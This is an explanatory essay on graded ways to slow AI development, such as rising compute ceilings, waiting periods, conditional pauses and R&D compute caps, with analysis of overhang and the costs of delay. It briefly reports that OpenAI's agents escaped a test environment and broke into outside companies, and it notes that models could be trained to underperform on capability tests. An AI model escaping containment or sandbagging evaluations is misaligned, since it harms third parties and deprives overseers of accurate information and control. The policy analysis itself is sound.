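# Adjusting the speed of AI development: graded alternatives to a halt

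## What it means to set the speed of AI development

In AI policy, pacing means setting how fast AI capabilities advance or spread, without stopping them. A company or government can do this by limiting computing power, making developers wait before they use a new model to help build the next one, tying further growth to safeguards, or widening access to a model in steps. These policies lie between the better-known positions that companies should build AI as fast as they can and that they should stop. Several of these policies had their first real trial only in 2026.

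People in the debate use the word "pacing" in at least two ways. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that pacing means that companies take enough time to align their models (to make them pursue what their developers intend) and to safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm it. He says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under the AI Futures Project's definition, pacing has worked if a capability arrives later than it otherwise would have. A company whose safety work happened to go quickly might meet Amodei's definition without delaying anything, though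 he also says outright that capabilities must improve more slowly than they do now.

### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability of its time. Much of the work on one happens before the main training run. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, divides the research cycle into six kinds of work: deciding what to pursue, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analyzing the results, and communicating them. *Research acceleration* (2026), from OpenAI, describes how the company's researchers think of an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behavior, and add the successful ideas to a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up all the others.

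The training run adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit a very large body of data. Further rounds of training follow, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens behavior that scores well. When the model is good enough, the company's staff start to use it. This internal deployment can begin long before release to customers, or go on without any release. It matters a great deal for pacing because staff use a new model partly to work on its successor.

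AI progress depends on computing power, algorithms, researchers and, increasingly, AI systems that do research. Computing power is the easiest to measure. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model, and R&D compute is all the computing a company uses to develop models, including experiments, data generation and failed runs. Forecasters also use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method achieves the same result with half the operations, a training run of unchanged size has twice the effective compute but still counts the same toward a limit on FLOP.

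Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that, if the trend continued, the largest models of 2030 would take 1,000 times the compute of the largest models when it was written. According to the report, three things could most credibly break the trend: a change in how society coordinates AI development (such as tight regulation or investors losing confidence), shortages of chips or energy, and AI taking over a substantial share of the research.

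That last change has already begun. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the work of building more capable AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and the company wrote that it had not reached that point. Partial versions exist at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. At OpenAI, until June 2026, AI agents ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, the research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

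These figures measure activity, which is only a loose guide to progress. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than its usage numbers, because the work agents do worst becomes the bottleneck. People there still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents therefore do only part of the research, and much of the argument about pacing concerns what happens as they do more of it.

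### Stopping, stopping on a condition, and slowing down

A halt forbids work above some limit for as long as it lasts. In an example from the policy proposal *Keep the Future Human*, the US executive branch asks companies to cease any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, while smaller runs continue. A fixed ceiling like this acts as a halt once the largest models have reached it, but a ceiling that rises on a schedule sets a pace for development. For example, a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP that triples every year would allow 3 × 10^27 FLOP after one year and 9 × 10^27 after two.

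A conditional halt takes effect when a specified condition is met. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Pause For Thought*, which summarizes a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, calls one version the "surgical pause". Developers would continue until just before AI becomes dangerous, then stop for about as long as their lead over less careful rivals allows. If the rivals were two years behind, the pause would last slightly under two years. Developers would need to know how close the danger is and how long their lead is, but perhaps nobody does.

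The trigger can also be what other developers do. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*). A condition can also determine when a halt ends rather than when it starts. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

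An adjustable speed always has a setting that somebody can change. One option from the AI Futures Project would have the US government require AI companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on openly published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Officials would track capabilities and adjust the percentages in response. If they raised the customer share to 100%, no compute would be left for frontier training, which would amount to a halt.

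Adjusting the speed of AI development in small steps makes a wrong decision less serious than it would be with a halt. Ending a halt is one large decision, and opponents of a halt in the 2023 debate expected that decision to become a political fight with little connection to the state of safety research. They also feared an overhang, a gap between what a limit allows and what companies could build immediately if it were lifted. Small adjustments reduce both problems, but someone has to keep measuring for as long as the policy lasts, and companies have a reason to game the measurement at every setting.

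### The four parts of a pacing tool

A graded tool needs a quantity to limit, a way to measure it, a rule that links the measurement to what a company may do, and someone to enforce the rule. The AI Futures Project's slightly longer list separates who audits from how much the auditor can see. Two versions of the same tool show why it helps to consider these parts separately.

In late November 2026 Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, a delay that could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The AI Futures Project had suggested that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier for this work. Both waiting periods limit how soon a new model can work on its successors, but the second is roughly twenty times as long. The AI Futures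 Project also assumes that the US government would enforce its rule, with auditors inside the companies judging which uses of a model count as AI research, whereas Anthropic made its promise voluntarily.

The quantity being limited determines where effort goes next. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that over the following week, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work it analyzed. Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop, so the total barely changed. The restriction limited work on Astra, but it would have failed as a limit on research in general.

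Dangerous capability, the quantity people care about, cannot be measured directly. Epoch AI calls compute, data and energy only rough proxies for it. Capability tests measure it more closely, but a company could train a model to underperform on them. Checking for that requires access to the company's internal systems, which is why so many proposals include embedded evaluators, outside assessors whose access to systems and staff is similar to an employee's.

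Besides setting a cap, a regulator can require a minimum share, tax one use of compute or subsidize another, or make publication compulsory to remove the advantage of secret research. Who should enforce the rule is the most political of the four questions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. This objection has force even if Amodei is sincere, because a company that sets its own limit can also relax it.

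The main families of tools differ in what they hold back:

| Tool | What it limits | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Rising compute limit | Computing for training or R&D, up to a ceiling that goes up over time | Better algorithms; all work under the ceiling |
| Compute floor | The computing left for capabilities research, by reserving a minimum share for other uses | Serving customers or safety research; efficiency gains that people devise |
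| Waiting period | Use of a newly finished model to develop later ones | Training; research with older models |
| Conditional scaling commitment | Training or release of a more capable model while stated safeguards are missing | Full speed once the safeguards are in place |
| Staged release | Who may use a model, and when | Training and, usually, internal deployment |
| Risk ceiling | The estimated probability of severe harm that a company may incur over a stated period | Any progress that keeps the estimate under the ceiling |

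Unlike the other measures, staged release mainly slows the spread of a capability that already exists. A company could restrict public access to a model for a year while using it to build the next two.

### From the pause letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

The idea of a graded limit is slightly older than the best-known call for a halt. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that the leading developers might one day need to agree on a cap on how fast the compute behind new models grows. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on March 22, 2023, quoted that passage, agreed with it, and declared that the time had come. But the letter called for a blunter measure than a cap, urging all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include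 all key actors", with a government moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

In the four-part scheme, the letter had a quantity (the power of new models), a rule (nothing above GPT-4 for six months) and possible enforcers, but no measurement. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using compute, so that the pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. The organizers also stressed that they did not want to ban AI research in general or systems already on the market.

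The companies did not pause. Even among people who feared AI, few supported a simple six-month pause. According to Astral Codex Ten, the organizers of the 2023 debate could not find anyone to defend it, although many of the participants had signed the letter calling for it. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so a pause of that length might not have delayed anything.

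Amodei objects instead that there was little to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a decent argument about laboratory research. It is weaker against the letter's proposals to use the months for shared safety protocols, outside audits and new regulators, because none of those had to wait for a more capable model.

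By 2026 the leading AI companies were talking about slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces this change through a few months of disclosures. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On June 4 the company called for a globally coordinated way to pause and disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of its internal code. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

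A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and more than 1,200 the next. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and senior safety staff at Google. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording.

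The signers ask the US government to back work across countries on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over its own development. They reason that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society may need the option of taking more time. Competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

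The signers do not ask anyone to slow down now, and they name no speed, date, threshold or preferred tool. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them. He told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they "don't want a pause" but do want the option of slowing later. Some signers would go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment that to survive "we must coordinate to slow down the race". He signed the same sentence as executives who may never want to use the tools, and it drew such broad support partly because it commits the signers to so little.

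Amodei has since detailed his own version in a three-step plan in September and a set of principles for legislation in November. The November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

The signers of the employees' statement write that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier, which is open to dispute. The AI Futures Project responded a week later that the US government could already require American companies to pace themselves, with little setup time, and that preparation would mainly make this cheaper and more effective. Both claims can be true if the missing tools are mostly international. An American regulator can send auditors into American companies but has no such power in China, and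 the AI Futures Project itself wants an international agreement to use verification hardware that does not exist yet.

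## When slowing down buys useful time

Extra time helps only if people can use it, which was the point of Amodei's objection to the 2023 pause letter. Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (June 2026) uses a similar idea to argue that a government that decides to slow AI progress should prefer a long, adjustable slowdown to a short pause. Calero is unsure whether slowing down is or ever will be desirable.

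### The critical window

The critical window is the range of capability in which preparation reduces risk the most. Each risk can have one or more such windows. For the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, Calero places the window just below the level of capability at which systems become dangerous. Models in that range are similar enough to dangerous ones to make experiments on them informative, and capable enough to help with the research. For unemployment, the window might open when AI has just begun to displace workers, because voters and politicians are most willing to act then.

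Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that safety research may be worth more when it is done late in AI development. Until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) exists, safety researchers have to study its precursors and guess at its design. He expects very rapid progress in the first weeks or months after they have the real system, then perhaps a year of fast progress, then years of slower progress as the tractable problems run out.

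The danger may also be concentrated late. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the stretch from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. If F is the fraction of that stretch already covered, the hazard from each further step is proportional to e^(κF), with κ = 2 ln 3. The hazard per step therefore triples by the halfway point and reaches nine times its starting value at the end, so three quarters of the total hazard falls in the second half. Capability in the model rises slowly for a year and then accelerates, so developers at full speed move quickly through the most dangerous part. The steepness of the hazard curve is an assumption, and nobody has measured it.

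### Shifting the curve or stretching it

Suppose that at the current speed AI will enter the window in 12 months and take six months to cross it. If a government orders a six-month pause today, AI will enter the window six months later but still cross it in six months. If the government instead waits until AI reaches the window and then halves the speed, the crossing will take 12 months, which adds six months when time is most useful.

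| Policy | Enters window (month) | Leaves window (month) | Months inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Six-month pause today | 18 | 24 | 6 |
| Half speed inside the window | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Six-month pause inside the window | 12 | 24 | 12 |

A well-timed pause does exactly as well as half speed, so this arithmetic supports good timing more than it supports slowing down instead of stopping. Calero prefers a slowdown because nobody knows where the window is, and people may not recognize it even when they are in it.

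Suppose extra time is useful only during a certain window, which lasts six months at full speed and could fall anywhere in a stretch of progress that takes 24 months at full speed. Half speed throughout is certain to add six months to the window, but it delays everything by 24 months. A six-month pause at a random point has about a one-in-four chance of falling in the window, so on average it adds a month and a half of useful time for six months of delay. Both policies average one useful month for every four months of delay, so the slowdown makes the benefit certain but is no more efficient.

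Slowing down becomes more efficient if people learn as they go and slow further when they see signs of danger. A complete stop produces no new models to learn from, so Calero wants limits that officials can adjust, such as a cap that rises at a changeable rate or a tax with a variable rate. He also thinks the period when slowing down is useful can shift, because after enough time at one level of capability, people need somewhat more capable systems to make much further progress in their preparations.

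Bostrom also warns that if people conclude that an early pause was pointless, they will be less willing to pause later, when it would help.

### Overhang and rebound

While a limit holds, chips and algorithms keep improving, which widens the gap between what is allowed and what is feasible (the overhang).

Suppose a limit lets effective compute double every year, while the amount that companies could feasibly use quadruples. After two years, permitted compute is four times its starting level and feasible compute is 16 times, so the gap is fourfold. After five years, the gap is 32-fold. With a complete pause, it would be 16-fold after two years and about 1,000-fold after five. A slowdown builds up less overhang than a pause because it allows some of the improvement to happen.

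If the government lifts the limit after two years, companies can jump fourfold at once, the equivalent of a year of unrestricted growth. Calero expects new investment to add to this rebound, because cheaper training and better algorithms raise the return on a large training run. If the rebound coincides with the critical window, an early pause is worse than no pause. In the example above, progress at one and a half times the usual speed would cross the window in four months instead of six.

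Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) describes a far larger rebound. It criticizes the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, a plan that Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. Under the proposed deal between the US and China, software progress would pause from about 2030 while computing power kept growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, a runaway burst of AI-driven AI research, about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be 25 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033 and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040, when a year's worth of change would take less than a day.

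According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the plan addresses this. If the deal broke down, the two countries would destroy the computing power built since it began, for example with kill switches that each country controls for the other's chips. This could eliminate the extra chips if the switches worked. But nobody can destroy an algorithm that researchers have already learned, and Forethought expects a software overhang to build up too.

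A rebound is not inevitable. *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), from the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, argues that one happens only if the limit ends suddenly or companies evade it, and only if progress can then catch up with where it would have been. A ceiling that rises gradually avoids a sudden end. Full catch-up is also doubtful, because a company will do better at a training run of 10^28 FLOP if it did one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. A company under a limit also misses out on revenue, investment, recruits and AI tools that would have sped up its later work.

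There is little historical evidence that technologies rebound after a slowdown. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress. The closest match was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 when war diverted industry to other uses. Jet engines improved in the meantime, and when jet-powered cars arrived in 1963, the record rose very fast for two years, though it never quite regained its old trend. Progress in fiber-optic cables stalled and then fully caught up, but technical difficulties within the field caused that stall.

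This is weak evidence about what would follow a short, sharp pause in AI, since few of these technologies went through an outside ban that ended abruptly. It is better evidence of how governments behave. Scientists halted experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 and later replaced the halt with strict guidelines. In the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten summarized, Matthew Barnett drew a more pessimistic lesson from other moratoria that became permanent. He feared that an indefinite AI pause would either end in a disastrous rebound or need ever harsher international pressure to sustain it.

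The overhang might also grow more slowly than the arithmetic implies. Chip companies improve their products partly by making and selling large numbers of them, and AI companies are among their biggest customers. Calero thinks a six-month pause would hardly affect chip progress, but that a five-year cap on research computing could reduce demand enough to slow it. The cap's effect depends largely on how many chips companies would still buy to serve existing models. AI developers are already short of computing power, so chipmakers might sell everything they can make even with a cap in place, in which case lower demand wouldn't reduce the overhang.

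### Why a growing gap is harder to enforce

Even if the limit lasted forever, companies' growing ability to exceed it (the overhang) would cause problems. Reaching the limit would cost less, so more companies and countries could do it, and anyone who broke the rules would stand to gain more.

In an essay about restraining AI capabilities, Joe Carlsmith, a writer on AI risk who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, estimates how long a paused leader would stay ahead of a rogue developer. He uses an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress might slow during a pause, since researchers would have less compute for experiments, or speed up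 if AI does more of the research.

A rising ceiling keeps the leader ahead for longer than a fixed one. If the leader's effective compute doubles every year, the same rogue, starting with a tenth of the compute, needs more than six and a half years to catch up. But it would still pass the leader's original level after two years and a few months, so a rising ceiling prolongs the lead without preventing others from reaching a given capability.

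*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a similar problem between a leader and a follower that agree to pause. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. After 24 months in which both sides comply, it would need only 5.7 months. An inspection system that took eight months to detect and prove a violation would be fast enough at first but too slow two years later.

As algorithms improve, governments could tighten compute limits or restrict the algorithms and chips themselves. Restricting research would mean policing what academics and startups work on, and Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to do this worldwide frightening in itself. He guesses that a large coalition could enforce compute limits with reasonable confidence for at least a few years, but doubts that this would work for decades.

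### The risk of lingering

Spending longer in the critical window gives spies more time to steal a powerful model and criminals more time to misuse one. Calero accepts that staying in the window without doing useful work could make things worse overall.

The hazard at any moment in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* makes the tradeoff explicit:

[h(F) + k(F) × (speed of progress)] × e^(−S)

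Here h(F) is the danger of having AI at level F, k(F) is the danger of moving to a new level, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. At full speed, the danger of having the systems and the danger of advancing them each make up half the total. Halving the speed doubles the time spent at every level, which doubles the danger of having the systems and leaves the danger of advancing them unchanged. Without additional safety knowledge, the total rises by half. The slowdown therefore has to produce enough knowledge to remove a third of this larger total just to bring the danger back to its full-speed level.

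Whether slowing AI development would provide useful time is an open question that depends on what people do with the extra months. Improving security against theft would help directly, but a slowdown in which companies only serve more customers might not.

### When a full pause is better

Calero lists conditions under which a complete stop could be better than a slowdown. One is that harm arrives suddenly at some level of capability instead of growing with it, because a slowdown would only delay reaching that level. Another is that there are no leading indicators, since slowing down is useful mainly because it lets people watch for warning signs. A pause also makes sense if preparation is about as productive now as it will be later, or if it needs more time than any realistic slowdown could provide.

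One person who replied to *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thinks we are doomed if the most complex AI systems in existence are always more complex than the ones we understand. On this view, the only workable slowdown would proceed in steps, with each halt lasting until scientists broadly agree that they understand the most powerful current systems. That standard is so demanding that development might never get past the first halt.

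A policy can also combine slowing and stopping. Calero suggests that the best approach may be to slow down on the way into the window, pause there for a while and then let capabilities rise slowly. Carlsmith likewise prefers restraint that is renewed at each level of capability, with a realistic way to earn permission for the next, over a single long pause meant to solve the problem for good.

### What delay costs

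Any slowdown also postpones the good that advanced AI might do. Bostrom measures this loss in lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is the life expectancy if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, launching it now gives people more expected years than never launching it when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x is below about 97%.

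That number comes from comparing "now" with "never", so it isn't an argument against waiting a few years. Bostrom's later models allow waiting, and in most of them the best delay is no more than a few years. The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate to slow rate. If safety improves quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it barely improves, waiting achieves little. Because he expects the most productive safety research to come once AGI exists, he often favors moving quickly to that point and then pausing before full deployment. In some scenarios he would speed up development before AGI. He and Calero both want to save the extra time for late in the process, but Bostrom is much more worried about wasting time before then.

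Carlsmith replies that a delay doesn't have to achieve much to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, people who care mainly about humanity's long-term survival should find a year's delay worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by about 0.1 percentage points. For people who care mainly about those alive today, the delay would have to cut that risk by about 1 percentage point.

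The same calculation works for the six-month delay in the window example. At 170,000 deaths a day, the delay would cause at most 31 million additional deaths, or about 0.4% of the world's population. To offset these deaths, the extra time would have to lower the chance of everyone dying by about 0.4 percentage points. Bostrom's models use a higher death rate, 2.5% a year, which would raise the required reduction to about 1.25 points. Either reduction should seem easy to achieve to someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone and that late safety research works, but not to someone who puts the risk at 1% and expects it to fall slowly. Carlsmith himself criticizes advocates of restraint who would pause even at a very low risk without asking how fast it is falling.

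Bostrom and Carlsmith also disagree about whose interests count. Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. Carlsmith considers it a glaring moral omission to ignore future generations in a decision that could end humanity. Counting them makes extinction much worse, which makes a delay easier to justify unless the world is very dangerous without advanced AI. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks it is. In 2023 he put the chance of death or severe decline over the next century at more than 50% without AI, compared with about a 20% chance that AI destroys the world. He still thought short, carefully designed pauses could help a lot.

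The economy could keep growing during a slowdown. Tom Reed summarizes an interview with a supporter of slowing down now, who expects growth to continue through a pause because companies are far from making full use of the models they already have. Even under the AI Futures Project's long delay, change looks fast by ordinary standards. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, introducing an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview about the plan, write that economic growth would roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

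### Whether capabilities set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question how much it matters to society how fast AI capabilities improve. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they think its effects will arrive at the pace that people and organizations change. The idea goes back to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

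They accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but they object to making the status quo a goal in itself, which they think people do when resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They would put more effort into reforming institutions and helping society withstand AI's harms, and they criticize both the industry and its opponents for focusing on capabilities.

This view is persuasive about jobs, because companies take years to reorganize around a new technology and a slower frontier doesn't affect the models they have already bought. It is less reassuring about hacking, since a criminal can use a capable model without waiting for any institution to adopt it. An AI company's staff can also use a new model to build the next one before hospitals or courts change. Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this concern by noting that open-ended research is still hard for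 AI. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. The team plans to repeat the tests as models improve, and a different result would strengthen the case for slowing down.

Their argument also affects estimates of the harm from delay. In their example from medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still go through years of clinical trials. If trial capacity is the limit, speeding up trials would save more people than speeding up AI. Slowing AI by six months would then postpone few cures, and the figure of 31 million lives would be a large overestimate.

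## Limits on computing power

Many proposals for slowing AI development would limit computing power, because more of it speeds up progress. Larger training runs have reliably produced more capable models, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and researchers with more computing power can test more ideas for new algorithms.

But nobody knows how quickly algorithms would improve if companies had less compute, which makes the effect of any such limit hard to predict.

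### A rising ceiling on training runs

The simplest design caps the computation allowed in any single training run and raises the cap over time. Regulators count the floating-point operations (FLOP) in each run. The cap applies to everyone but affects only the few companies that train the largest models.

The most detailed proposals set fixed ceilings. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaving smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, an existing Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would be a halt, as they intend.

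A rising ceiling would need many of the same controls as the draft agreement. Under that agreement, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (or the equivalent, worth about $500,000) outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, each performing roughly 10^15 operations a second, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. The limit on chips would therefore make secretly exceeding the limit on operations very slow.

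Somebody also has to decide how the ceiling changes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points out that better algorithms soon make any fixed threshold obsolete. It suggests that an expert panel revise the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. The EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to update its compute thresholds without full approval from Parliament.

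They propose a pause, so their threshold only has to go down. A government that wanted to set a pace would have to raise the ceiling by a planned amount and also lower it to offset better algorithms, and the reduction could easily be larger than the rise. If algorithms became ten times as efficient in a year and the government wanted effective compute to double, it would have to lower the ceiling to a fifth of its previous level.

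Companies can also improve their models without a larger training run. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. A limit on training compute set at GPT-4.5's level would not have prevented GPT-5.

Developers can also get around the ceiling by moving computing out of the training run that regulators count. In distillation, they train a model on the output of a larger one. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and needed 3% of its training compute. Estimates of training compute usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, and a regulator who followed that convention would miss it too. Distillation can't push the frontier forward by itself, since the larger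 model has to be trained first, but it would help other developers get close to the frontier with much less compute.

A company could use existing models to generate a huge amount of training data, then train on it in a run that stays under the compute ceiling. Or it could train up to the ceiling, stop, and begin a "new" run from where it left off. To prevent this, the rule would have to count all the compute that went into a model, including the compute used to generate its training data.

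Even a perfectly enforced cap on the computing power used in a single training run would leave most research unrestricted. Calero estimates that final training runs use only about 10% of R&D compute, although his figure comes mainly from one company in one year.

### How much a ceiling slows progress

Suppose governments allow the largest training run to at most double each year. How much this slows AI development depends on how fast runs would otherwise have grown and how fast software is improving.

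According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. The compute needed to reach a given capability also falls each year because of better data and algorithms, but the rate of this software progress is much less certain. In February 2026, Ho guessed that it was about 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2x and 50x.

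Effective compute grows by the product of the two rates, which is 5 × 10 = 50-fold a year without the ceiling and 2 × 10 = 20-fold with it. If capability follows the logarithm of effective compute, so that every tenfold increase adds the same amount of capability, progress under the ceiling runs at log 20 ÷ log 50, or about 77%, of its normal speed. A year's worth of progress would then take almost 16 months.

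Capability scores rise approximately with the logarithm of compute. The best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while compute has grown exponentially over the long run. Under the ceiling, the score would rise by about 11 points a year.

The result changes a lot with the estimate of software progress:

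| Software progress per year | Effective compute, no limit | Effective compute, runs double yearly | Speed, runs double yearly | Speed, runs stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 10x | 4x | 60% | 30% |
| 3x | 15x | 6x | 66% | 41% |
| 10x | 50x | 20x | 77% | 59% |
| 50x | 250x | 100x | 83% | 71% |

A limit on compute achieves less the faster software improves. Older estimates of software progress made these limits look stronger. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, including one by Amodei, all of roughly 3x or 4x a year. The forum post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives a much higher figure, but it measures how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Developers who are catching up can use distillation, so the figure is probably too high for progress at the frontier.

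Growth in training compute might also slow without any policy. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5x a year, and companies cannot expand their training runs faster than the chip supply forever. If unrestricted growth in training compute fell to 2.5x a year, a cap that let it double each year would barely slow progress, leaving it at 93% of its normal speed.

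### A yearly ceiling on research computing

Calero would rather limit all of a company's R&D compute. His proposal would set a hard yearly ceiling for each company, tax R&D compute progressively as the company approaches that ceiling, and limit single training runs as a backstop. The tax would begin only above a threshold, to spare small developers. A company could earn a higher ceiling by showing that it can manage faster progress safely.

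The hard part is deciding what counts as research. A company generates training data by running a finished model, so the chips do the same kind of work as when they answer a customer's question. Under Calero's test, computing counts as research if the company controls it and its output helps R&D. That includes generating training data and paying to use another company's model for research.

The obvious way to cheat is to report compute used for research as compute used for serving customers. Calero suggests a rough check, which is to subtract the compute a company uses to run models for customers from the total it owns, then compare the remainder with its declared R&D compute. The check depends on an accurate figure for customer use, which a cheating company would inflate. The limit on single training runs helps because a huge run is harder to disguise than thousands of small experiments.

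The backstop also prevents a company from legally concentrating its compute allowance in a single training run. Without it, if final training normally takes 10% of R&D compute, a company could give up its experiments and use the whole year's allowance for one run ten times the usual size. Its research would suffer later, but its next model might be much more capable.

Ceilings for individual companies give them a reason to split into several firms, each with its own allowance, so regulators would have to treat related firms as one. A uniform ceiling also affects only the leaders, a problem that is harder to avoid. Smaller rivals can keep growing until they reach it, which brings more companies close to the frontier and, as Calero admits, makes some risks worse. The leaders can also learn from research that others publish, so Calero thinks slowing algorithmic progress might require a ceiling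 for the whole field as well.

This design works slowly. A company that loses research compute today still has its algorithms and any half-finished projects, so the effect on its models might not appear for a year or more. In an emergency, the limit on training runs would do more.

### When a tax works better than a ceiling

A ceiling fixes the amount of computing but leaves its cost to industry uncertain, while under a tax officials know the cost but can only guess how much computing companies will still use. The better choice depends on how harm grows as computing increases. If a little more research compute could take AI past a dangerous threshold, a tax set slightly too low could be disastrous, so Calero favors a ceiling for risks such as loss of control over AI. If harm grows smoothly, as it might with broad social disruption, a small error in either direction matters less and a tax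 is better.

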